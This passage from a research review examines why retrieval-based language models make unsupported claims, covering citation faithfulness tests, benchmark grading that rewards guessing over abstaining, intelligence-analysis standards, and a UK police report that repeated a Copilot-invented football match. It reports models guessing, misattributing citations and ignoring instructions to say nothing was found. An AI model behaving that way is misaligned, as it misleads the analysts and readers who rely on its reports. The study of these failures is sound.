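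The pattern was less regular in longer prompts. *HELMET* (2024) placed the answer at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the answer was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start.

*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) hypothesizes that models miss information in the middle of long texts because ordinary training doesn't teach them that any position may hold something crucial. The researchers generated questions whose answers depended on a segment of about 128 tokens somewhere in a text of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on them. After this training, the model missed much less of the information in the middle. This suggests that position effects come from training and that developers can largely remove them.

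All these models are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may not have the same blind spots. The tests measure whether a model finds an answer, not what it does when it misses one. A missed passage leads to an unsupported claim only if the model answers without it instead of abstaining.

More recent evidence comes from audits with fewer controls. For example, Onweller and colleagues found that research agents' citations supported a smaller share of their claims when the agents could use their tools more often.

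Passages that are nearly relevant can also cause errors. Wu and colleagues retested GPT-4o and Claude Opus after adding four more documents to each question, chosen for their similarity to it. Accuracy fell, and more answers matched neither the altered document nor the model's own earlier answer. However, the models repeated the altered document's false value less often.

Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study in which researchers took questions that models had answered correctly without any added text and put an irrelevant passage before them. In over 60% of cases, the models no longer gave the correct answer.

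In Joren and colleagues' datasets, lengthening the retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens made it sufficient to answer modestly more questions, but going from 6,000 to 10,000 made almost no difference. Retrieving more than 6,000 tokens therefore offered little to offset the drawbacks of longer prompts.

### What happens inside the model

Experiments on inputs and outputs show that what a model learned in training competes with the text it is given, but they don't show how. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked for this competition inside Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, and later tested two other Llama models. They used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had already marked which answers contained unsupported text.

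A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates in two ways. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, including those in the retrieved passages. Some, called copying heads, tend to raise the probability of the tokens they attend to. Feed-forward networks transform the list using weights fixed in training, and earlier research suggests that these weights store much of the model's factual knowledge. After the last layer, the model turns the list into probabilities for the next token.

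Sun and colleagues devised a score for each. For an attention head, they took the 10% of retrieved tokens that the head attended to most and averaged the lists of numbers that represent them in the last layer. They then compared this average, $e$, with the list for the newest token, $x_n$:

$$\text{context score} = \frac{e \cdot x_n}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert x_n \rVert}$$

The score is close to 1 if what the model is writing resembles what the head attended to. For a feed-forward layer, they worked out which next token the model would have predicted just before the layer and just after it, as two probability distributions $q$, and measured the distance between them:

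$$\text{knowledge score} = \mathrm{JSD}\left(q_{\text{before}} \,\|\, q_{\text{after}}\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the layer changes nothing and grows as the layer shifts the prediction.

The model used the passages less and its stored knowledge more when its answers contained errors. Of its 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a lower average context score in answers with errors than in answers without them. The heads most strongly linked to errors tended to be copying heads, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.46. Knowledge scores in the later feed-forward layers were higher in answers with errors.

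To test what causes the errors, and not only what correlates with them, the team altered parts of the model. They replaced the attention patterns of 32 copying heads with random noise and, for comparison, did the same to neighbouring heads in the same layers. They also multiplied by ten the output of the five feed-forward layers most closely linked to errors, and compared this with amplifying adjacent layers. In both cases, the model assigned much lower probability to the error-free answers than it did when the neighbouring heads or layers were altered.

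The researchers also tried a gentler change in the opposite direction, strengthening the copying heads and weakening the feed-forward layers whenever the two scores indicated a likely error. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful.

Sun and colleagues took answers that contained errors and checked which part of the source the attention heads had focused on. In 77.5% of cases, it was the part that exposed the error. The model had usually attended to the right text, but the information was lost before it reached the output. This may be why an answer can quote from a passage and still be wrong about it.

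The evidence for this causal account has several weaknesses. Unsupported sentences resemble the source less than supported ones almost by definition, so a low context score may partly reflect the error rather than its cause. The disruptive interventions show that a model needs its copying heads to reproduce a good answer, but not that these heads fail when it writes a bad one. Jeripity Venkata cites research that found attention heads whose main function is to recall stored facts, so copying and recall aren't cleanly divided between parts of the model. The Llama models are also small and old by current standards. The scores may still help developers detect errors from a model's internal activity, even if the causal account is wrong.

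### Citations attached to an answer already formed

A model can also make a correct claim but choose its citation badly. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited document supports the statement and also helped cause the model to write it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that readers of cited answers usually assume this causal link but nobody verifies it.

To test the link, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They had it answer real search questions from five retrieved passages. They then added a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a passage that had not been the source, and ran the question again. The added phrase carried no information about the question, so a model that cites the passages it used should have ignored it.

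| Where the researchers planted the phrase | Answers that cited the altered passage |
|---|---|
| A passage chosen at random | 12% |
| A passage the model considered relevant but had not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The percentages cover only reruns in which the model repeated the original statement, between 63% and 70% of the total.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control that the original lacked. They measured how often the model cites the same passage when nobody has planted anything in it, and subtracted:

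$$\text{effect of planting} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{not planted})$$

The control shows that the raw citation rate in the last row of the table does not measure the effect of planting. If the model has already cited a passage for another sentence, it will probably cite that passage again, whatever the researchers add to it. In Khan and Bhuyan's own runs, 79% to 90% of answers cited such a passage after planting, but 100% did without planting, because the researchers had selected passages that the answer cited.

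Counting only citations attached to the right sentence reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. With Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, planting four words in a retrieved but uncited passage moved the citation for 14% to 15% of claims on two question sets based on Wikipedia, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set based on web pages. These rates are far below 57%, which shouldn't be quoted as a general figure. Differences in both the models and the procedures could explain the gap.

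In one of their cases, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added only four words, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

Real collections contain many passages that share words with a claim without supporting it, such as the child-support statutes that Westlaw's tool cited for food stamps. Matching on surface wording would produce this kind of misattribution. But the test doesn't prove that the model answered from memory. It may have read about Ledger in the article, written a supported sentence and then attached the wrong citation number. In either case, the citation doesn't reliably show where the sentence came from.

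Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. The agents chose citations no more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. The samples were only large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so the tests could have missed smaller improvements. The result is not surprising, since the reward didn't depend on citations.

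### Why training rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) centres on the same gap between what developers reward and what readers need. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, and they offer one argument for how these errors arise and another for why they persist.

The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a vast amount of text. Kalai and colleagues show that anyone can use such a model to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, by accepting those to which it gives a probability above some threshold. If the model writes few errors, this sorting must work well. Conversely, if the statements are hard to sort, the model must write errors. With some small correction terms left out:

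$$\text{error rate of the model} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate of the sorting}$$

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

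Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable because a model can always answer "I don't know", though other writers have concluded from results like these that it is inevitable. In the second part of their argument, they explain why models don't abstain more often. After pretraining, developers refine a model and compare it with rivals on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is right with probability $p$ therefore averages $p$ points from guessing and zero from abstaining, so guessing scores better even if $p$ is tiny. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

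They propose that benchmarks state a confidence level $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad p > t$$

At $t$ = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% confident.

The two parts of the argument apply differently once a model has documents. The birthday result is about facts the model has to remember, so it mostly stops applying if the birthday is in a retrieved passage. The point about grading applies to any model. Kalai and colleagues write that grading answers as right or wrong still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer, as could happen with Joren and colleagues' questions with insufficient text. Grading doesn't explain why a model misreads a passage that contains the answer,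 and Kalai and colleagues accept that search may not prevent such errors.

The incentive to make unsupported claims is even stronger than the one Kalai and colleagues describe. They count a true statement as a success whatever its source. A benchmark that grades only truth gives full marks to a model that finds nothing in the documents and answers correctly from memory, so it rewards some unsupported claims. Their mathematics would allow a stricter definition of error that includes such claims. But the theorems assume that the training data contain no errors, and few web documents would meet that assumption under the stricter definition, because few limit themselves to what some set of passages supports.

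Definitions also limited earlier work in this line of theory. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defined a fact as anything that the source of the training text could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The framework also covered only text generated without a prompt. The 2025 paper adds prompts and abstention, but not a test of whether an answer follows from a given document.

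The account of grading is also an argument, not an experiment. Kalai and colleagues did not train one model with credit for abstaining and another without it, so they can't say how much of the guessing the incentive explains. Joren and colleagues' results suggest that it can't explain all of it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's developers faced the same benchmarks as other developers, yet the model declined every question when it had no documents and answered most of them when it had some. Something about having text in the prompt made it answer, and grading may explain why developers haven't trained that tendency away.

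### What better search would fix

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 questions by hand, which allows a rough estimate. Suppose a perfect search step had found sufficient text for all 115, and each model had then made errors at the same rate as on the 63 questions that already had such text.

| Model | Wrong answers, actual | Wrong answers if all text had been sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 3% |
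| GPT-4o | 14% | 13% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26% | 14% |

Perfect search would have removed most of Claude's wrong answers and about half of Gemini's, but almost none of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was wrong about as often with sufficient text as without it, partly because it abstained so often when the text was insufficient. The samples are small, and the questions with insufficient text may have been harder in other ways. Still, the value of better search depends on the model, and a developer can measure it by labelling about a hundred questions.

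Better search also gives a model fewer occasions to guess, regardless of what its training rewarded. It would help with long prompts if it returned fewer, more precise passages. Returning more passages is the easier way to avoid missing something, but it could make the distraction worse.

A model's memory is more likely to agree with accurate and current documents, so a search step that favoured them would make conflicts with training rarer, though it would not eliminate them. GPT-5.1 failed to give the right answer for 8% of earlier events and 13% of later ones, even with a true passage in the prompt and permission to use its own knowledge. When the documents are right and the model's memory is out of date, the outcome depends on the model and its instructions.

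Better search can do little about the failures that Sun and colleagues studied, because in most of them the model had already attended to the right part of the source. It also would not correct the citations that moved in Khan and Bhuyan's test, because the passage that supported the claim was in the prompt every time.

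## Tests on geopolitical reports and news files, and what intelligence summaries demand

Most experiments on why models depart from their documents used short questions with one right answer, but intelligence analysts have to combine many reports that overlap, contradict each other and contain speculation about the future. A few tests come closer to that work. As in the simpler experiments, systems were better at finding the right text than at using it.

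### Questions about geopolitical reports

*GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 415 public reports on wars, sanctions, elections, cyber threats and similar subjects. The reports come from 122 publishers, including think tanks, international bodies and humanitarian groups. Most of the reports are analytical assessments, and 45 track propaganda or disinformation. The reports mix facts with interpretation and forecasts, much as intelligence reports do.

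Gemma, a Google model that anyone can download, wrote the questions and the reference answers. It first listed what each report could and could not answer, because an early version of the method had produced absurd pairings, such as a question about oil prices for a methodology handbook. It then wrote up to 20 questions per report and answered each from eight retrieved passages. The team ran the model on its own hardware because commercial services often refused to process text about wars and humanitarian crises. This process produced 5,525 question-answer pairs.

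The team tested 15 search systems on the 4,980 questions that passed a quality check. Every system placed a passage from the right report in its top ten for at least 93% of questions. Depending on the system, the top ten contained only 74% to 89% of the exact passages that the reference answers cite.

BM25, the standard keyword formula, did as well as the best neural models. Solopova and colleagues think this is because the reports and the questions share many distinctive names of people, places and organisations. BM25 also had an advantage because it was part of the search step that chose the passages used for the reference answers.

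BM25 found 89% of the cited passages for factual questions but only 78% for questions about risks, which are harder. If a model receives only one of two relevant passages, the missing one may contain the caveat.

For the reading test, the team removed the search step. Six models answered 250 of the questions using the same passages as Gemma, and GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 (broken) to 3 (excellent). The table gives the results for the best of the six, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The question counts are estimated from the benchmark's mix of question types, which the sample kept.

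| Type of question | Questions in the sample | Answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | about 172 | 28% |
| Comparative | about 31 | 38% |
| Inferential | about 36 | 47% |
| About risks | about 11 | 70% |

The 70% figure comes from so few questions that the true rate could be from about 40% to 90%. The rise from factual to inferential questions is less likely to be due to chance.

A "flawed" answer is any that scored below 3, so the term includes minor faults. The published averages allow an estimate of how many were serious. Let $a$ be the share of answers that scored 1 and $b$ the share that scored 2. About 34% of all answers were flawed, and the average score was 2.56, so

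$$a + b \approx 0.34, \qquad 3 - 2a - b = 2.56$$

This gives about 10% broken answers and 24% with minor faults, counting omissions and needless refusals as well as unsupported claims. On faithfulness to the passages alone, 9% of answers got the lowest score, and the average of 2.69 implies that about another 13% had a minor fault, so roughly one answer in five contained something the passages didn't fully support.

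Even these figures are uncertain. Three analysts rated a shared set of 100 items from the benchmark, and all three agreed on the overall rating for only 54% of them. Average kappa across the six rating scales was 0.24, which is low, partly because most items got top marks. Most disagreements were over whether an item deserved a 2 or a 3, the boundary between flawed and good answers. The analysts were members of the research team or their colleagues, and they rated Gemma's questions and answers. The team relied on GPT-5.4 alone to rate the six readers' answers.

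Some of the flaws may also come from the benchmark. GPT-5.4 classified 6% of all the questions as unanswerable from their passages, and the reading test did not exclude such questions.

All six readers were open-weight models well below the current frontier. A leading model would almost certainly make fewer mistakes, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. The order of difficulty is more likely to carry over, which is a problem for intelligence work because it depends heavily on inference and risk assessment, which were among the harder tasks.

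### Unsupported interpretation in a news file

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, examined what such errors look like. They gave three AI tools a file on attempts to ban TikTok in the United States, as a journalist might. It held 300 documents, about half news articles and half legal documents, plus five academic papers. They asked five questions, from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a specific one about testimony and data in particular court cases. They repeated each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except in ChatGPT, which accepted only 100.

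ChatGPT (running GPT-5) and Google's NotebookLM used retrieval, while Gemini 2.5 Pro took in the whole file of about 923,000 tokens at once. One of the researchers checked every answer sentence by sentence.

Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one hallucination, which Hagar and colleagues define as a plausible but unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. The paper gives the counts as 4 of 10 for Gemini and 6 of 15 for ChatGPT, but ChatGPT gave only 10 answers, so the two counts appear to be swapped.

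Other figures in the paper support this reading. Faulty answers contained an average of 4 errors for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. If Gemini gave six faulty answers and ChatGPT four, the total is 36 errors, and the five most serious make up 14% of them, the same percentage the paper reports. The swap doesn't affect the rates.

Most of the errors were interpretations that the documents didn't support. The tools described an article as "written for a general audience" or a filing as meant for lawyers, when nothing in the text indicated either. In one of the most serious cases, ChatGPT presented a ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the cited document. Few of the errors were invented names or numbers, although several answers contained made-up quotations.

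The other common error was attribution drift, which also appeared in Westlaw's answer about the Second Life lawsuit. A senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok, and worries that a news article attributed to a source became the tool's own assertions. Sometimes a tool hedged with a phrase like "is seen as" but didn't say who saw it that way. Readers then lack information they need to judge the claim, such as whether the speaker had direct knowledge or something to gain.

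Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's lower error rate to its citations. The difference could also be chance, because NotebookLM gave only 15 answers, two of which had errors. Retrieval alone can't explain the difference, because ChatGPT used retrieval too. Because the study had one annotator and covered one topic, it is better evidence of the kinds of error than of how often they occur.

### What several documents have in common

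An analyst often wants to know which points appear in more than one report. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can identify these points. They used artificial news articles and conversations written around known pieces of information, so they knew which documents contained which points. Five models, all from 2024 or earlier, summarised sets of two to ten documents on a given topic.

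Belem and colleagues count a point in a summary as hallucinated if it doesn't match their list of expected points. By this measure, up to 45% of the points in news summaries and up to 75% in summaries of conversations were hallucinated. When they checked more than 700 points by hand, most of the errors were vague remarks, repetition or facts about a different topic. Of GPT-4o's 55 errors in ordinary news summaries, about a fifth distorted a detail and none was an outright invention. Most of the points counted as hallucinated would pass a check against the documents, so the 75% is not a rate of unsupported claims.

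The distortions did include attribution drift, with one person's opinion turned into a general claim.

The researchers then asked for only the points that at least two documents shared, because agreement between documents can make information more trustworthy. The error rate rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. In a manual check of news summaries based on two documents, 59% to 67% of the errors were points that appeared in only one document. A reader who had asked for shared information would wrongly believe that both documents supported these points.

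Going from two documents to ten barely changed most models' error rates, but the summaries left out more of the relevant points. The models also often wrote a summary when the documents contained nothing on the requested topic, despite an instruction to reply that they had found nothing. GPT-4o did this in up to 44% of cases. These rates are probably out of date. None of the test documents contradicted each other, though analysts deal with conflicting sources all the time.

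### Writing reports at TREC

*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with real news and human assessors. Systems searched about four million articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, then wrote short reports in English with citations. Each request explained who wanted the report and why. In one, an archaeologist preparing an expedition asked about theories of how the Incas built Machu Picchu.

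Thirteen teams took part in the track. They included the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences at North Carolina State University, which works on tools for intelligence analysis, and the Center for Computing Sciences of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA).

Assessors who could read the cited articles checked whether those articles supported each sentence. A sentence passed only if every article it cited fully supported it. A sentence that took a date from one article and a place from another, and cited both, would therefore fail because neither article supported the whole sentence.

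The table shows the system with the most supported sentences, the one that covered the most key facts, and the IDA system that scored highest on support. The scores are for reports of up to 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words.

| System | Supported sentences, mostly human judges | Supported sentences, automated judge | Key facts covered, mostly human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Language Technology Center of Excellence, Johns Hopkins | 64% | 93% | 18% |
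| Laboratory for Analytic Sciences | 31% | 73% | 23% |
| IDA | 47% | 65% | 13% |

A fact counted as covered only if the sentence containing it was supported, so unsupported sentences lowered both scores. No system had the best score on both.

Humans made most of the judgements behind the scores in the first and third columns, but an administrative error left 7,961 of the 25,032 undone. The organisers filled these in with GPT-5 Mini, which was very strict. The resulting support scores closely matched those from counting every missing judgement as unsupported, so the best system's 64% may be too low.

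Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is "quickly becoming" a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks. The automated scores of over 90% fit that conclusion, but the human scores don't, even after allowing for the strict rule and the missing judgements. Some of the organisers work at the Johns Hopkins centre whose system ranked first for support.

Automated scores can be misleadingly high when a system's own checks resemble the judge's. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that filtered its output with a citation check before submitting it. The filter raised its support score from 0.83 to 0.99 under RAGTIME's automated judge, but the paper warns that filtering with a check similar to the judge's procedure is circular. In TREC's separate RAG track, human judges gave versions of the same approach scores between 0.59 and 0.80.

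The RAG track is also more lenient than RAGTIME. Upadhyay and colleagues explain that its assessors check only the first passage a sentence cites and give partial credit. In one of their examples, a sentence about Jackie Robinson, the first Black player in modern major league baseball, said that his breaking of racial barriers still resonates but that racial inequality remains a critical concern. The cited passage mentioned his entry into baseball, and the sentence earned half a point, where RAGTIME would have given it none.

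Analytic writing may be especially hard for automated judges to assess. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank RAND, tested how well models could classify a claim's faithfulness to a policy report. The six categories separated problems such as unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies and conflicting opinions. The models chose the right category 48% to 54% of the time. Choosing among six categories is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict, but an intelligence reviewer needs distinctions of this kind.

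### Drafts for analysts

In *SMARTBOOK*, Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues (2023) built a prototype for intelligence analysts. The prototype grouped news about the war in Ukraine into events, generated strategic questions about each event and answered them in short summaries with links. It used OpenAI models of the time, so its error rates are of historical interest only.

Citations appeared in 97% of sentences, but an automated judge found that the cited text fully supported only 69% of sentences. Citation precision was 65%. The researchers also asked an analyst with ten years' experience to edit 94 summaries until they met professional standards. The analyst removed less than 2.5% of the text and mostly added evidence.

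The editing result looks much better than the citation scores, for several possible reasons. The judge was a small, older model and may have rejected good citations. The analyst may also have accepted true or plausible statements without checking each one against its link. The editing study measured whether the draft was useful to an expert, not whether its citations supported it.

Ten analysts with government or military experience also tried the system. They examined its sources closely at first but checked less as they grew used to it. Eight of the ten agreed that the information was accurate and reliable. If analysts do the same at work with a tool that is usually right, human review will catch fewer of its errors.

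Experts who reviewed model-written reports on cyber attacks for *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) often found the drafts "generally accurate but sparse", with too little about a hacking group's past campaigns and usual victims. The models also invented technical details, including attack techniques and the digital traces that defenders use to recognise an intrusion. A defender who searches a network for an invented trace will waste time and may miss the real one.

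### What US intelligence products must contain

The tests above mostly check whether a source supports a sentence. US rules for finished intelligence require more. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets them out in two directives. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers the analysis, and ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers citations.

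Under ICD 203, analysts should describe how good their sources are, based on factors such as the source's access to the information, its motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and whether someone may be trying to deceive the reader. They should also acknowledge important gaps in what they know and significant evidence against their judgements.

They have to express uncertainty in fixed terms. The directive provides two sets of words for the same seven probability ranges, and the table gives the first set.

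| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how solid the basis for a judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. An analyst can judge an event likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on one poor source. To prevent confusion, the directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

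Analysts must also separate what their sources report from what they themselves assume or conclude. This is difficult for systems instructed to write only what the retrieved text supports, because a judgement goes beyond its sources and will often fail the test of whether a reader would accept "According to this passage, ...". A system that only repeated its passages might never make an unsupported claim, but its output wouldn't meet the standard in ICD 203, under which analysts should make difficult judgements even at the risk of being wrong, provided that they label them as judgements and explain their reasoning.

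ICD 206 requires a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The endnote should refer to "the most original source" that presents the information in a usable form. If an agency report and a newspaper both carry one person's account, the analyst should trace that account back as far as possible. The directive also strongly encourages a summary of the sources as a whole that covers their strengths and weaknesses and identifies which of them corroborate or contradict each other.

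Retrieval helps meet part of these requirements, since a system that records which passages it used can produce links for the endnotes. ICD 206 covers only designated types of finished product, so a rough summary that helps an analyst decide what to read first needn't meet it. The risk is that sentences from the rough summary end up in the finished product.

### Three passages about a bridge

An invented example shows how a summary can fail these standards when the search step has worked well. An analyst asks whether the bridge at Orlec is open, and the system retrieves three passages:

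- Passage 1, an informant report: "A local lorry driver stated that the Orlec bridge closed on Monday."
- Passage 2, a news item: "The Orlec bridge closed on Monday, a lorry driver told this newspaper."
- Passage 3, a note on a satellite image taken on Monday: "No vehicles visible on the bridge. Heavy cloud over most of the frame."

A later paragraph of the informant report says that the driver also spoke to the newspaper. That paragraph doesn't mention the bridge, so it ranks low in the search and never reaches the model. The system writes, "Three sources confirm that the Orlec bridge closed on Monday", and cites all three passages.

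All three passages are relevant, and the bridge may really have closed. But the summary omits that both texts cite the driver as their source for the closure. Without that attribution, a reader has no reason to ask whether he saw the barriers himself or only heard about them.

The summary also counts him twice. The newspaper repeats his account, so it adds no independent evidence that the account is true.

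The satellite image of an empty bridge is only weak evidence that the bridge had closed, but the summary presents it as confirmation. Cloud may have hidden the traffic, or the satellite may have passed at a quiet moment.

Some arithmetic shows how much the double counting matters. For independent pieces of evidence $e_1, e_2, \ldots$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{closed} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{open} \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{P(\text{closed})}{P(\text{open})} \times \prod_i \frac{P(e_i \mid \text{closed})}{P(e_i \mid \text{open})}$$

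Suppose the analyst starts with a 20% chance that the bridge closed, which is odds of 0.25, and that the driver is four times as likely to report a closure if there was one. An image this cloudy would show no vehicles 70% of the time if the bridge were open and always if it were closed, so the image multiplies the odds by about 1.4. The news item leaves the odds unchanged, because the newspaper would print the driver's account whether or not it was true.

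| How the evidence is counted | Odds | Probability | Term in ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One informant and a weak image | 0.25 × 4 × 1.4 = 1.4 | 58% | Likely |
| The informant counted twice, and a weak image | 0.25 × 4 × 4 × 1.4 = 5.6 | 85% | Very likely |
| Three reports as strong as the informant's | 0.25 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16 | 94% | Very likely |

Counting one man as two sources moves the judgement from barely "likely" to "very likely". The word "confirm" is stronger still, since a reader will probably take it to mean the question is settled.

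A citation check would catch only part of this. A strict judge would reject the image as support for the closure but might well accept both texts. If the system then removed the image and wrote "Two sources confirm that the Orlec bridge closed on Monday", every citation could pass, and the summary would still count the driver as two sources. The number of independent sources depends on how the documents relate to each other, so comparing the sentence with one passage at a time can't establish it.

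A version closer to the directives would read:

> A local lorry driver reported that the Orlec bridge closed on Monday. A newspaper carried the same driver's account. A satellite image from Monday shows no vehicles, but cloud covered most of the frame. The bridge likely closed. Confidence in this judgement is low because it depends mainly on one person, and it is unclear how he knew.

The first three sentences contain reporting, the fourth gives a judgement with its likelihood, and the last explains the confidence separately. A finished product would also need endnotes, and probably information about the driver's record as a source.

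Better ranking by similarity wouldn't produce this version. Copies of the same account closely resemble the question and each other, so they tend to rank high together. Details about a source's access or motives often share no words with the question. A search also can't return a report that doesn't exist, so the model has to infer that nobody has asked the highway authority.

A capable model with the full informant report might well spot the repetition, especially if instructed to trace every account to its origin. Developers could also store a record of who told whom alongside each document. Both measures would help, but they go beyond retrieving relevant passages. *Trusting Sources and Machines* (2026), a project of the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, starts from the same weakness. According to its summary, current retrieval pipelines often can't rigorously assess or clearly communicate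 uncertainty in their sources or their own output.

### What is publicly known about error rates

Few published studies measure how often AI tools for intelligence work make unsupported claims. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies, mostly on AI in open-source intelligence, which uses public information, and in cyber investigations. More than 20 of the studies named hallucination as a concern. Only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system hallucinated, and it reported a rate of 4% for a system that used retrieval. Palmieri and colleagues describe the test conditions as favourable and impossible to reproduce.

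The 4% figure is therefore weak evidence about other tools, or about the same tool on harder material. The review may also have missed some measurements, because its studies were chosen by expert selection rather than through a search that others could repeat exactly.

The Ukraine prototype and the TREC entries add some evidence from systems linked to intelligence or defence research. But they are research systems, and their scores aren't error rates for the tools that agencies or armed forces use daily. Those tools may run newer models and search classified collections, and analysts may check the results, so their error rates could be much lower or higher. Agencies may have tested these tools without publishing the results.

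In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an undated entry in a list for researchers, the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing ask how to verify that a model's summaries meet ICD 203. They call the ability to summarise everything the agencies know about a topic "too powerful a tool to ignore", but add that nobody would trust a human analyst who made up sources.

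Rules for citing AI have developed faster than public testing of it. Federal News Network reports that ODNI issued a standard in December 2024 for citing public and commercial information, including the output of generative AI. Such a citation usefully tells readers that AI was involved, but they still need the original documents to check what it wrote. An unsupported claim has already reached a British police intelligence report, which included a football match that never took place.

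## Case report: a nonexistent football match in a British police intelligence report

On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa three weeks later. These groups advise councils on how to hold events safely, and this one relied heavily on advice from West Midlands Police. After the ban drew international criticism, the force gave the group a written report on the intelligence behind that advice. The report listed Maccabi's most recent match in the UK as a game against the London club West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The two clubs have never played each other. The force had taken the claim from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

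*Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the preliminary findings of the policing inspectorate, which Cooke led at the time. His inspectors had interviewed 20 people and reviewed about 200 documents. MPs on the Home Affairs Committee published their conclusions in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). The Independent Office for Police Conduct, or IOPC (2026), was still investigating five people in August 2026.

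### The path of the claim

British police run large operations with three levels of command. A gold commander sets the strategy, a silver commander turns it into a plan, and bronze commanders each carry out part of the plan. In a letter to the committee, Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, described how the claim moved through these levels. The table combines his account with the main surrounding events.

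| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | The force's intelligence manager uses Copilot to research Maccabi's last match in the UK and emails the results to the silver commander, who notes them in the operational plan |
| 17 September | The intelligence manager includes the match in a briefing to the first gold meeting |
| 1 October | A chief inspector talks to Dutch police about disorder when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024 |
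| 7 October | The force briefs the safety advisory group |
| 10 October | The gold commander writes to the group's chair, who had asked for a clearer rationale for a ban |
| 16 October | The force briefs the group again, and the group bars Maccabi's supporters |
| 24 October | The group meets to reconsider, with the silver commander's written report, which contains the false match |

The force used other sources besides Copilot. Guildford told MPs that an officer had first checked a system that football officers across the country use for intelligence on earlier matches. According to the exchange quoted by JOE, the officer found nothing relevant there and then searched Google. The empty result should have been a warning, because police in London would probably have filed something if Maccabi had played there in 2023.

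The claim had been inside the force for almost seven weeks when it appeared in the report, and several people had passed it on. The committee found that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence" on its information. The silver commander wrote the report, and the force's most senior level approved it. Cooke found that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and that the bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. But the West Ham claim began with an intelligence manager, so involving specialists might not have stopped it.

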